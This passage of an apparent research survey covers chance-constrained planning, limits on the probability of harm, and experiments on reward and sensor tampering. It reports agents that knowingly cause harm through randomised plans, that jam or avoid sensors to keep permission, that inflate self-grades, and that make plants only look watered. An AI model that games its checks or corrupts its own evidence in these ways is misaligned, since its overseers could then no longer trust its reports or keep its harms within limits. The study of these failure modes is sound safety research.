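Kwiatkowska and colleagues added psychological games to PRISM-games, a program for checking how systems with several decision-makers behave. They use it to study how people behave in traffic, among other things. For single-round games, the program goes through the actions each player might use and solves for the probability of each action. For games with several stages, it works backward from the end, assuming that the relevant beliefs concern only the current state.

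In equilibrium, every belief equals the probability of what it is about, so the program can replace the beliefs with the players' probabilities of acting. The proposal that goes to two reviewers then reduces to two conditions on a, the probability that the first reviewer accepts:

3a ≥ 1 or a = 0

1 ≥ 3a or a = 1

Only a = 0, a = 1/3 and a = 1 satisfy both. One can write similar conditions for Bob's proposal to Alice. If v(p) is what a proposal is worth to him, they are

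v(p) ≥ 0 or p = 0

0 ≥ v(p) or p = 1.

With the smooth penalty, v(p) = 1 − 2p and the only solution is p = 0.5. Setting v(p) to 1 up to p = 0.5 and to −1 above it represents the prohibition, and then there is no solution. A designer could use this kind of check to find rules that leave no equilibrium, but it would not reveal whether an agent could gain by deceiving itself, because replacing beliefs with true probabilities removes every false belief from the model.

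## Planning algorithms with limits on the probability of harm

Most of the models so far contain no prohibition, so applying them to prohibitions took some inference. Engineers who write planners for robots and aircraft include a limit on the probability of harm in the problem itself. A limit of 10% can still mean several things, depending on when the agent has to meet it.

### Limits on cost and limits on chance

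A *constrained* Markov decision process has a cost as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy π that earns the most reward on average while keeping its average total cost within a budget ĉ:

maximize V_R(π), subject to V_C(π) ≤ ĉ.

If the agent can't see the state, it calculates both averages from its belief state, and the model is a constrained POMDP. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a rover's energy use and the length of a dialogue as examples of costs.

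*Chance-constrained* planning limits a probability instead. The designer lists the states and actions that count as failures, and the agent must keep the probability of ever failing at or below Δ:

P(a failure at any step | b0, π) ≤ Δ,

where b0 is the belief state at the start. Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived this probability, called the *execution risk*, for agents that plan with belief states. They tried their planner on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science robots.

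A chance constraint is harder to plan with than a cost budget because it depends on the whole history. One solution is to add a record of the past to the state, such as whether a failure has already happened. The designer can then assign a cost of 1 to the first failure and 0 to later ones. This makes the average total cost equal the probability of failing, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary cost budget. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses this kind of conversion, adding one number to the state.

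### The job under a plan-level limit

Suppose the agent from the running example has a plan-level limit of 0.1 and a free sensor that is always right. It finds the job safe 70% of the time and harmful 30% of the time. It runs every safe job, which adds no probability of harm. If it also runs a harmful job with probability h, its total probability of harm is 0.3h, so it can set h as high as 1/3 without exceeding the limit. At h = 1/3, it runs the job 70% + 10% = 80% of the time and causes harm 10% of the time.

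The agent causes all of that harm deliberately. It knows that the job will destroy the data, but still runs the job on some outcomes of a three-way random draw. The plan satisfies the limit because the limit applies only to the forecast the agent made before it looked.

| Evidence | Best plan under the limit | Job runs | Harm occurs | Agent's benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
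| none | run it one time in three | 33.3% | 10% | 0.033 | −0.067 |
| 95% sensor | run it after "safe", and 30% of the time after "danger" | 77.5% | 10% | 0.078 | −0.022 |
| perfect sensor | run it if safe, and one time in three if harmful | 80% | 10% | 0.080 | −0.020 |

The last column is negative throughout, so the agent and the owner of the data would together do better if the job never ran. But the agent has no reason to avoid evidence, because it can always ignore a reading and keep its old plan, whose total risk stays the same. At q0 = 0.05, where Rabin's rule agent refuses a free sensor, an agent with a plan-level limit would run the job whatever the sensor showed, so the reading would leave it no better or worse off.

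A ban on coin tosses would rule out these plans but would not reliably prevent deliberate harm. Santana and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, as *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out. Suppose the job is harmful if the disk has one of three faults, each with probability 0.1, and the sensor shows which. Under a deterministic policy, the agent can still run the job when it finds the first fault and refuse when it finds either of the others. It again causes harm 10% of the time.

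### When a price can replace the limit

A designer could instead charge the agent for harm. With a price λ, the agent maximizes

L(π, λ) = benefit(π) − λ · (harm(π) − 0.1),

where harm(π) is the plan's total probability of harm. This expression is the *Lagrangian*, and λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. The preference agent already pays a price of λ = 1.

With the perfect sensor, running a harmful job is worth 0.1 − λ. The agent therefore runs every harmful job if λ is below 0.1, causing harm 30% of the time, and runs none if λ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1 it is indifferent, and L is 0.08 whether it runs all harmful jobs, none, or one in three. L at this λ equals the largest benefit the agent can get within the limit, but it doesn't show which of the tied plans stays within the limit. The limit is weak, because the best plan treats the lost data as if it were worth 0.1, when the harm has size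 1.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the two values match for a general class of policies, and that limits and penalties lead to the same set of best trade-offs. Randomization matters here. Suppose the agent has no sensor and cannot randomize its choice, but can run a slower version of the job, which is worth 0.02 and causes harm 10% of the time.

| Choice | Benefit | Harm occurs | Worth at price λ |
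|---|---|---|---|
| leave the job | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| slower version | 0.02 | 10% | 0.02 − 0.1λ |
| ordinary version | 0.1 | 30% | 0.1 − 0.3λ |

Under a limit of 0.1 on the probability of harm, the agent chooses the slower version. No fixed penalty λ would produce that choice, because the slower version beats leaving the job only if λ is below 0.2 and beats the ordinary version only if λ is above 0.4. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, explains that fixed penalties can reach only the points on the convex envelope of such a trade-off curve. The designer would have to solve the constrained problem first to find out whether the desired point is on the envelope.

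If the agent can choose at random, it no longer prefers the slower version. It can instead run the ordinary version with probability one third, which also causes harm 10% of the time but earns 0.033 on average.

Even if an agent can randomize, fixed rewards may never produce the required behavior. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in the space between them. From the space between, it can enter either region. From a region, it can stay or go back. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. But suppose the designer gives it a reward of 1 for each step in between and λ for each step in a region. If λ is above 1, the agent can earn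 the most by staying in the first region it enters. If λ is below 1, it earns the most by spending half its time in between, which leaves too little for the regions. If λ is 1, every policy earns the same, so the rewards give the agent no reason to choose one that meets the requirements.

Their solution is to keep changing the prices while the agent acts, and to train it to respond to the current prices. If this were applied to a long series of jobs with a perfect sensor, the price might rise by 0.009 after each harm and fall by 0.001 after each job without harm. The agent would run harmful jobs whenever the price was below 0.1. The price would stay near 0.1 and be below it about a third of the time, which again means harm in 10% of jobs.

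This guarantee holds only in the long run. If the penalty starts at zero, it takes about 50 jobs to reach 0.1, and the agent destroys data in about 15 of them. The penalty also depends on an accurate record of past harm, and if none of that harm were recorded, it would stay at zero.

### A limit that applies again after each observation

Ho and colleagues consider it a flaw that the ordinary constrained POMDP allows an agent to violate its limit deliberately. In their example, a rover can drive through tunnel A, which earns more, or tunnel B, which has no rocks. Rocks in tunnel A would cause 10 units of wheel damage, and the expected damage must not exceed 5. The rover starts with a 50% belief that tunnel A is rocky and makes an observation that is right 80% of the time. If it sees rocks, its expected damage in tunnel A is 8. Otherwise it is 2. The average is 5, so a plan to take tunnel A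 whatever the rover sees satisfies the limit, even though the expected damage exceeds 5 once the rover has seen rocks.

So half the time the rover sees rocks and drives over them, with an expected cost of 8, even though the safe tunnel is still open. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

The rover would also abandon this plan if it replanned after seeing rocks, because applying the limit afresh would make it switch to tunnel B. In a simplified version of the problem, a standard planner earned 12 on average when it kept to its original plan. It earned only 6.12 when it replanned at each step, because it had chosen its first move on the assumption that it would later accept the rocks. A rover that foresaw its later caution would make a different first move and earn 10. Everitt and colleagues found the same time-inconsistency in agents whose predictive models change, but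 here the model stays the same and only the starting point of the limit moves.

Ho and colleagues therefore apply the limit at every belief the agent might reach:

expected cost of the steps taken so far + expected cost from here on ≤ ĉ.

An agent under this limit provably never needs to randomize. If a coin toss selected a forbidden action, taking that action would still exceed the limit. In the running example, the agent may not run a job it knows to be harmful, even if it does so only one time in three.

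In six test problems, a standard planner for ordinary budgets broke this stricter limit in 36% to 75% of runs. Replanning lowered this rate in most of the problems but raised it to 78% in one. Ho and colleagues' planner for the stricter limit never broke it. Its reward was sometimes much lower, as in a larger tunnel problem where it was 1.03 instead of 1.61. It also scales less well to large problems and may never finish on some.

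The budget shrinks as the agent takes risks. After a "safe" reading from the 95% sensor, each job uses up 0.022 of the 0.1 budget, so the agent can run at most four such jobs. The amount deducted is the risk the agent assigned to the job when it acted, so if it had persuaded itself that each job carried a risk of 0.01, it could run ten.

### A limit on the belief itself

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that a chance constraint averages over what the agent might observe later. Suppose a robot must be safe with probability at least 0.7 after its next move. It will then make one of three equally likely observations, after which its probability of being safe would be 0.1, 1 or 1. The average is exactly 0.7, so the constraint allows the move, even though one time in three the robot will learn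 that it is very likely in danger.

They propose to test each future belief separately. In the terms used here, the condition is

P(q ≤ τ at every future belief) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the share of possible futures in which the agent may exceed the threshold. With τ = 0.3 and ε = 0, the robot may not make the move. With ε = 1/3, it may.

Santana and colleagues partly avoid the averaging by applying the chance constraint at every later belief where the robot still has to act, but each application still averages over everything that could follow. Their quick test for discarding unsafe actions can miss some, so the planner has to check the remaining actions again. The test that Zhitnikov and Indelman use for ε = 0 is exact for the futures the planner has sampled.

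Their alternative can give the robot a reason to switch off its sensor before the move. Without the sensor, the robot would learn nothing, so its probability of safety would be 0.7 in every future and the move would pass even with ε = 0. The robot would be in danger just as often, but it would never know when. A chance constraint does not create this incentive because, as Zhitnikov and Indelman show, the observations cancel out of the calculation when the sequence of actions is fixed.

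*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) adds a limit on the belief that the robot holds after moving but before it observes anything. This limit would not close the gap, because that belief is 0.7 whether the sensor is on or off. The method's main advance is to remove unsafe actions from the search as soon as it finds them, along with their effect on the estimated value of earlier actions. The robot can therefore stop planning at any time and still have an action that is safe, judging by the futures it has examined. Planners that search for the right penalty for risk meet the limit only once the search has converged.

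Zhitnikov and Indelman also criticize the chance constraint for becoming stricter as plans grow longer. To have a 90% chance of getting through 20 independent steps safely, a robot needs an average chance of about 99.5% of getting through each one. A limit on each belief requires only 90% at each step, however long the plan is, but it does not cap the total risk. The growing strictness is therefore a fault only if the designer does not care about the total risk.

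| Where the limit of 0.1 applies | Job with a free perfect reading | Job with evidence of the agent's choice | Number of independent jobs allowed if each has q = 0.022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| once, to the whole plan | runs 80%, harm 10% | runs 80%, harm 10% | four, sometimes five |
| again at every later belief, less the risk already taken | runs 70%, no harm | runs 77.8%, harm 7.8% | four |
| to each belief separately | runs 70%, no harm | runs 77.8%, harm 7.8% | no limit |

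The rules in the last two rows forbid the agent from knowingly causing harm, but the agent can gain by influencing what it knows, as Rabin's rule agent can.

Averaging costs over the states in a single belief can also hide danger. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente, 2026) therefore replaces each step's expected cost with its *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of the states the agent might be in. Suppose the worst share is 10% and the job has a 5% chance of harm. Harm makes up half of that share, so the cost is 0.5 instead of 0.05. With a 10% share, the job is worth running only if q is at most 0.01.

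This charge is a belief-dependent cost, not a prohibition. The agent's payoff falls steadily from 0.1 at q = 0 to zero at q = 0.01 and stays there, so free evidence can't hurt it, just as it can't hurt a preference agent. A prohibition with τ = 0.01 would forbid the same jobs, but free evidence could then hurt the agent.

### How ConstrainedZero enforces its limit

ConstrainedZero combines a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and keeps a running average of how each action turns out. The network takes a summary of the belief state and estimates how much reward is still to come, which actions look promising, and how likely a later failure is. Moss and colleagues train the network on simulated runs, recording whether a failure followed.

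For each action, the search combines the immediate probability of failure p with the estimated later probability p′:

p + δ(1 − p)p′,

where δ controls how much later failures count. With p = 0.02, p′ = 0.05 and δ = 1, the result is 0.069. The planner averages these figures over the futures it has simulated and chooses the best action whose average is within the threshold. The averaging that Zhitnikov and Indelman criticize is therefore still present.

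A strict threshold might rule out every action, so the planner adjusts it for each belief. It raises the threshold when the action just explored is too risky and lowers it otherwise. If the target is 0.1, one risky action raises the threshold nine times as much as one safe action lowers it. The final threshold is never below the target, and it always admits the least risky action found. The planner may therefore act even when every option is dangerous. The threshold may also end up above the target when a safe action is available, so the target is not a strict limit.

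Moss and colleagues ran three tests, with 100 runs each:

| Task | Target failure rate | Failure rate | Failure rate with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| find a position and stop there | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| avoid another aircraft | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| store carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5% | 69% |

The fixed threshold may do so badly because the search gives every action above it a score of zero, so when every action exceeds the threshold, the planner cannot favor the less dangerous ones. In the first task, Moss and colleagues also tried an otherwise similar planner with penalties for failure ranging from 10 to 1,000. None of these penalties gave a better combination of safety and reward. With only 100 runs, however, the standard error of a 1% failure rate is about 1 percentage point.

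Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2024 paper raises another doubt. The network learns from simulations before the agent starts work, and nobody knows how far off its estimates will be if reality differs from the simulator.

ConstrainedZero's limit is defined over the whole plan, but in use the planner replans at each step from its current belief, with the full target as its limit. An agent that had just learned that the job was harmful therefore could not carry out an earlier plan to run it one time in three. But the planner does not subtract risks it has already taken. If it ran a job with a 0.08 risk of harm and then unexpectedly got the chance to run another, it could take a further risk of 0.1, for a total of 0.17.

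ConstrainedZero also leaves the penalty for failure out of the reward, so its agent is a rule agent in Rabin's sense. This works well in the position-finding task, where the agent sees its position more clearly near a light and the limit gives it a reason to look before it stops. In the running example at q0 = 0.05, the same planner would tend to leave a free sensor unread, as Rabin's rule agent does.

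### Two acts that each pass the limit

In 2006, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described a problem for absolute moral rules that apply only above some probability. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose shooting him is wrong if he is innocent, and a rule forbids it when the probability that he is innocent is too high. Then suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes. The rule may permit shooting either one, because each is probably guilty, but forbid shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is too high.

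The same thing happens with jobs. Two independent jobs with a harm probability of 0.06 each pass a limit of 0.1. The probability that at least one does harm is

1 − 0.94² = 0.116,

so together they exceed it. An agent with a limit on each act could turn this to its advantage. If a single job affects two disks, each with a 0.06 chance of losing data, the rule forbids it. Split into one job per disk, the rule permits both halves.

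A plan-level limit gives a consistent answer. The agent may run one job and, about 71% of the time, the other as well. The limit that Ho and colleagues use permits only one job, because it leaves 0.04 for the second. But with a plan-level limit, the designer has to decide what the plan includes. If it covers a single day, the agent can run one job before midnight and the other after. If it covers a year with hundreds of useful jobs, the agent has to refuse nearly all of them. If two agents each have their own allowance of 0.1, they can run one job each.

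The total also depends on how the risks are related. If both jobs are harmful in exactly the same circumstances, such as when a shared disk has a fault, the probability of any harm stays at 0.06 and the pair is within the limit. If they are never harmful at the same time, the probability is 0.12. ConstrainedZero's formula assumes independence, so it would give 0.116 in every case. An agent limited by this formula would have to refuse some combinations that are safe enough, and near the threshold it could accept one that is too risky.

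### Fixed models and honest sensors

All these calculations require a model of how actions change the world and how observations arise. In the standard versions, the model is correct and stays fixed during the run, and the agent uses it both to plan and to update its beliefs. The designer also has to list every outcome that counts as harm.

If the model includes sensor corruption, the forecast includes the harm that a jammed sensor would hide, so jamming does not loosen a plan-level limit. The agent does better by keeping the perfect sensor working, because if it jammed the sensor, it could run the job only one time in three and would earn 0.033 instead of 0.08.

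This protection lasts only as long as the agent is held to the forecast made in advance. If the agent jams the sensor and a planner then starts again from a belief that treats the reading as accurate, the new forecast shows no danger and the planner permits the job. A planner that replans at every step needs a belief update that accounts for the earlier jamming.

If the planner's model leaves out sensor faults, a plan-level limit is no more reliable than a belief-level one. If the sensor that the model treats as perfect is stuck on "safe", the planner would calculate a 10% probability of harm, but the actual probability would be 30%.

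Some newer planners do not assume a correct model of the world. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), the agent can see its current state but does not know at first how its actions change that state. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) starts from an approximate model of a robot's motion and aims for a plan that succeeds on the real robot with probability at least 1 − α. That probability is an average over planning problems of the kind the robot will face. A 90% guarantee could therefore hold even if the robot always failed on one of ten equally common kinds of problem, as long as it always succeeded on the other nine.

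## Experiments with language models and with people

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses its delusion box because it can work out that it would get less reward otherwise. A trained system might never make that calculation, and a person might care about something the theoretical model leaves out. Experimenters have therefore given trained systems and people a reason to influence a belief, or a signal that stands in for one, and observed what they did.

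### Language models that grade their own answers

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, begins with a short proof. Every reward lies between 0 and 1. In every state, the agent has a tampering action that raises its observed reward to 1, while no honest action earns more than r on average, where r is below 1. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, an agent that always tampers earns

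1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is the most any policy can earn. An agent that works honestly for one step and then tampers forever earns at most r + γ / (1 − γ). This is lower by at least 1 − r, so the best policy tampers at every step, however much the agent cares about the future.

The proof is simpler than Ring and Orseau's argument because it assumes the agent always has a tampering action that works. Ring and Orseau's agent had to discover the delusion box and might have been wrong about it.

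Africa and Ting tested whether training would lead to tampering by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. In the first version, an external score set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

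On summarization, reward in the third version rose to about 0.95, while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external score, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. The second and third versions used the same prompts, so the difference of 0.37 comes from linking the grade to the reward. The other 0.55 is overconfidence the models showed without any incentive.

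Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more tempting when a task is ambiguous, but part of the difference between tasks may come from how inflation is calculated. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right when it graded itself, so its inflation on sums could not exceed 0.25.

The experiment made tampering very easy, since the model only had to write a high number. Training that strengthens whatever earns reward would produce high grades even in a system that didn't represent why they were rewarded. A grade is also a statement rather than a belief, so a model might write 1 while some internal estimate of its accuracy stayed the same. But if a rule relied on the model's own report of the probability of harm, a false report would be enough to get permission, whatever the model's internal estimate. Larger models might also behave differently,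 and Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

### Agents that tamper when they should do the task

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied a case where the best policy tampers only briefly and still does the task. An agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It has three "needs": to see new things, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows over time and falls when the agent satisfies it. The agent earns a reward for reaching the goal, plus an extra reward equal to the fall in D, the sum of the squares of the needs.

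D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The extra rewards over an episode add up to the first value of D minus the last, so they can't total more than 0.75. An agent that doesn't reach the goal therefore can't earn more than this.

One action resets all three needs to zero. This is observation tampering because it changes the reward function's input. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. Yet agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, they learned in none of 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it.

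The agents had not become skilled at tampering either. Their behavior was close to random. They pressed reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14% for random choice. This was enough to collect over 90% of the possible extra reward. Metoyer suggests that these frequent small rewards drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this.

The next table covers one group of settings, with 20 runs in each row.

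| Extra reward and reset | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| no extra reward | 11 |
| extra reward, no reset | 20 |
| extra reward, free reset | 1 |
| each reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| each reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| each reset costs 1 | 20 |

The extra reward helped the agents learn, but once they could tamper with it, they did worse than with no extra reward. A small penalty for tampering solved the problem. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough. This was one of 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that failed.

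Removing the reset works like a perfectly enforced ban on tampering, so the table also compares a ban with a penalty. Both worked, although agents learned faster under the ban. But neither depended on the probability of harm, and all the runs used the same learning algorithm, so the results may not carry over to other agents.

These results are a reason for caution with causal diagrams and other methods that examine only the best policy, because an agent may fail by tampering even when its rewards favor doing the task. It may also tamper in ways that nobody trained it to. As Metoyer recounts, Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

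### Tampering with what a sensor shows

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small version of the delusion box. An agent has to water tomato plants by walking over them, and at each step every plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent earns reward for each plant that looks watered. If it steps on a bucket, all the plants look watered, whatever their real condition.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of this task. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal.

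| Model | Score for plants that looked watered | Score for plants that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The gaps show that three of the models benefited from the bucket, but not that they meant to deceive themselves. A model that didn't know the goal could have stepped on the bucket by chance. In another task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking appeared to accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect.

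Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the apparent score in four other tasks, which widened the gap between apparent and real performance. None of those tasks let the agent alter its observations, so the result does not show whether training would make a model use the bucket more.

*REALab* (2020) is a simulated world that stores the agent's feedback in objects the agent can disturb. In one version, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to test a remedy for tampering on agents that were supposed to collect apples.

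Under *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and only the rated action becomes more or less likely. Suppose an agent chooses between working and tampering with equal probability. The supervisor rates work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With decoupling, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action is being rated, so both ratings rise by 5 on average, to 6 for work and 5 for tampering, and the agent learns to work.

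An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes. When a similar agent learned from the supervisor's approval of the action it took, the rate fell to 26%, and decoupling reduced it further to 12%. With another learning method, decoupling reduced the rate from 18% to 6%, the same as for an agent whose feedback couldn't be corrupted. Much of the improvement therefore came from approval alone. As in MONA, learning from approval removes the incentive to prepare for later tampering.

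The proof that decoupling works assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions by the same amount. If the agent could raise only the rating of tampering, decoupling would not help. Also, the supervisor in the experiments was a program trained on the true rewards, so it could already identify good actions.

### Promises and guilt

Experiments with people can test motives that depend on someone else's beliefs. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had 230 pairs of people play a trust game. Player A could opt out, which in the basic version gave each player $5. If A stayed in, player B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had been selfish or the roll had been unlucky.

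If B feels guilty about letting A down, B should be more likely to roll when B thinks A expects it. To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the B players, after they had chosen, to guess the probability that the A players who stayed had given to a roll. Guesses within five percentage points earned $5. In some groups, one player could send the other a written message before the game.

| Each player's payoff if A left | Who could send a message | Pairs | B players who rolled | Average guess of those who rolled | Average guess of the others |
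|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | nobody | 45 | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| $5 | B | 42 | 67% | 73% | 45% |
| $5 | A | 46 | 39% | 70% | 50% |
| $7 | nobody | 48 | 25% | 69% | 42% |
| $7 | B | 49 | 49% | 67% | 37% |

In every group, the B players who rolled thought A was more likely to expect it than those who didn't roll. This fits the guilt model, but it doesn't prove that B's belief about A's expectation caused the choice. People often assume that others think as they do, a tendency called the *false consensus effect*. Suppose half of the B players always roll and half never do, whatever A expects. If those who roll think that most people would, they will think that A expects it, while the others will think the opposite. Their average guesses might be 70% and 40%, much like those in the table, even though nobody feels guilt.

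Messages from B raised the share of B players who rolled by more than 20 percentage points at both payoffs, while messages from A had no clear effect. Among the B players who could send a message, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of the others. But the players who promised may have already planned to roll. Their average guess about A's expectation was only 8 points higher than the others' guess, which looks too small to explain a 46-point difference in behavior.

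Charness and Dufwenberg considered whether people simply dislike lying, and argued that this would not explain why guesses and choices were related even without messages. But false consensus could explain that relationship. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, separated the two motives experimentally and found that changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises. He concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. A desire to look good to the experimenters is a less likely explanation, because *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results from a double-blind version of the experiment.

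### Telling people what others expect

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing guilt aversion*, tested the effect of expectations more directly. They asked recipients how much they expected to get, then told each donor their recipient's answer. They also designed the questions to encourage honest answers, since a recipient who hoped to influence the donor would have a reason to exaggerate.

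This rules out the false consensus effect as an explanation, because a donor's character does not affect what a stranger expects. In all three experiments, the correlation between expectations and generosity was close to zero, whereas if guilt were a strong motive, donors should still have given more to people who expected more. One experiment was a *dictator game*, where the donor decides how much to give. The other two were trust games, one of which hid the donor's action from the recipient.

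This is better evidence about whether expectations cause generosity than the correlations in the earlier experiment. It suggests that a stranger's expectation has little effect by itself, at least on average. Some donors might have given more to a hopeful recipient while others resented the expectation and gave less, which could have canceled out the effect. Expectations might also matter more when the donor has encouraged them, such as by making a promise.

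### Testing a rule against a penalty

Even if expectations did affect generosity, experiments like these could not show whether people felt guilty about falling short of them or followed a rule that depended on them. In the trust game, suppose the guilt B feels about keeping the money is equivalent to losing $10 × τ, where τ is the probability A assigns to B rolling. Keeping the money is then worth $(14 − 10τ) to B and rolling is worth $10, so B rolls if τ is above 0.4. Someone who felt no guilt but followed a rule against keeping the money when τ was above 0.4 would make the same choices.

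The experimenters could tell the two apart by letting B decide whether to see A's answer. Suppose B thinks τ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5.

| | B's average payoff without looking | B's average payoff after looking |
|---|---|---|
| B feels guilt | 10.5 | 11 |
| B follows the rule | 14 | 12 |

The guilty B would pay up to $0.50 to see the answer, while the rule-following B would pay up to $2 to avoid it.

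A similar experiment with machines would keep the task and the estimate of harm the same, and vary only whether that estimate set a penalty or decided what the agent was allowed to do. A limited search for work on corrupted cost signals found no such experiment, though it did not cover studies of people who choose between a rule and a preference. Several studies come close:

- Moss and colleagues compared a limit on the probability of failure with various penalties, but judged them by reward and failures and not by what evidence the planner sought.
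- In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019), an outside attacker falsifies the costs, so the agent has no choice about tampering.
- One of the agents that Uesato and colleagues tested faced both a penalty and a cutoff based on the estimated probability of tampering, so its results can't separate the two.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) also proposes constrained learning as a remedy for an agent that exploits its reward. Metoyer reports that the agent earned close to the maximum reward by gaming a sensor but never achieved its real objective.

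Rabin's model suggests how to design the missing experiment. Three groups of agents could decide whether to run the job worth 0.1, with a starting harm probability of 0.3. The first group would lose 1 whenever the job did harm. The second would lose q, the estimated harm probability, whenever it ran the job. The third would face no penalty but could run the job only if q was at most 0.1.

The experimenters would first show the agents fixed values of q. All three groups should run the job when q is below 0.1 and not run it when q is above 0.1. This step would also reveal any that had not learned the task, like most of the agents in Metoyer's experiment.

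The agents would then choose between the 95% sensor and a lenient one that reads "safe" for every harmless job and a quarter of the harmful ones. After a "safe" reading from the lenient sensor, q is 0.075 / 0.775, or about 0.097, so the rule permits the job. In a final round, the agents could also jam the 95% sensor so that it always read "safe", and the program that calculates q would not account for the jamming. The table shows the best average payoff from each choice.

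| Group | 95% sensor | Lenient sensor | Jammed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for actual harm | 0.053 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Penalty equal to q | 0.053 | 0.0025 | 0.078 |
| Rule that q must be at most 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.0775 | 0.1 |

If the agents respond to these incentives, only the third group will choose the lenient sensor in the second round, and both the second and third groups will jam the sensor in the last round. The first group tests whether a penalty for real harm removes the incentive to tamper. Without the second group, an experimenter might wrongly attribute tampering to the rule when any use of a corruptible estimate would encourage it.

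Software should enforce the rule, because a language model given only written instructions may generate reasons to ignore them. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that models trained toward a behavior increasingly generated arguments that it was justified, even when given written principles that required the opposite.

The same design would work with people, but a rule enforced by software would not show whether people's own moral rules work the way Rabin describes. To test that, experimenters could let participants earn money from an activity that might take money from a charity, and offer them a free, accurate reading of the risk. Anyone who refused the reading would not be acting like Rabin's preference agent. They might be protecting their permission to act, or they might dislike bad news. Varying the starting risk would help separate these motives. A rule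 agent would refuse the reading when the risk was low enough to permit the activity but want it when the risk was too high, while someone who disliked bad news might refuse it in both cases.
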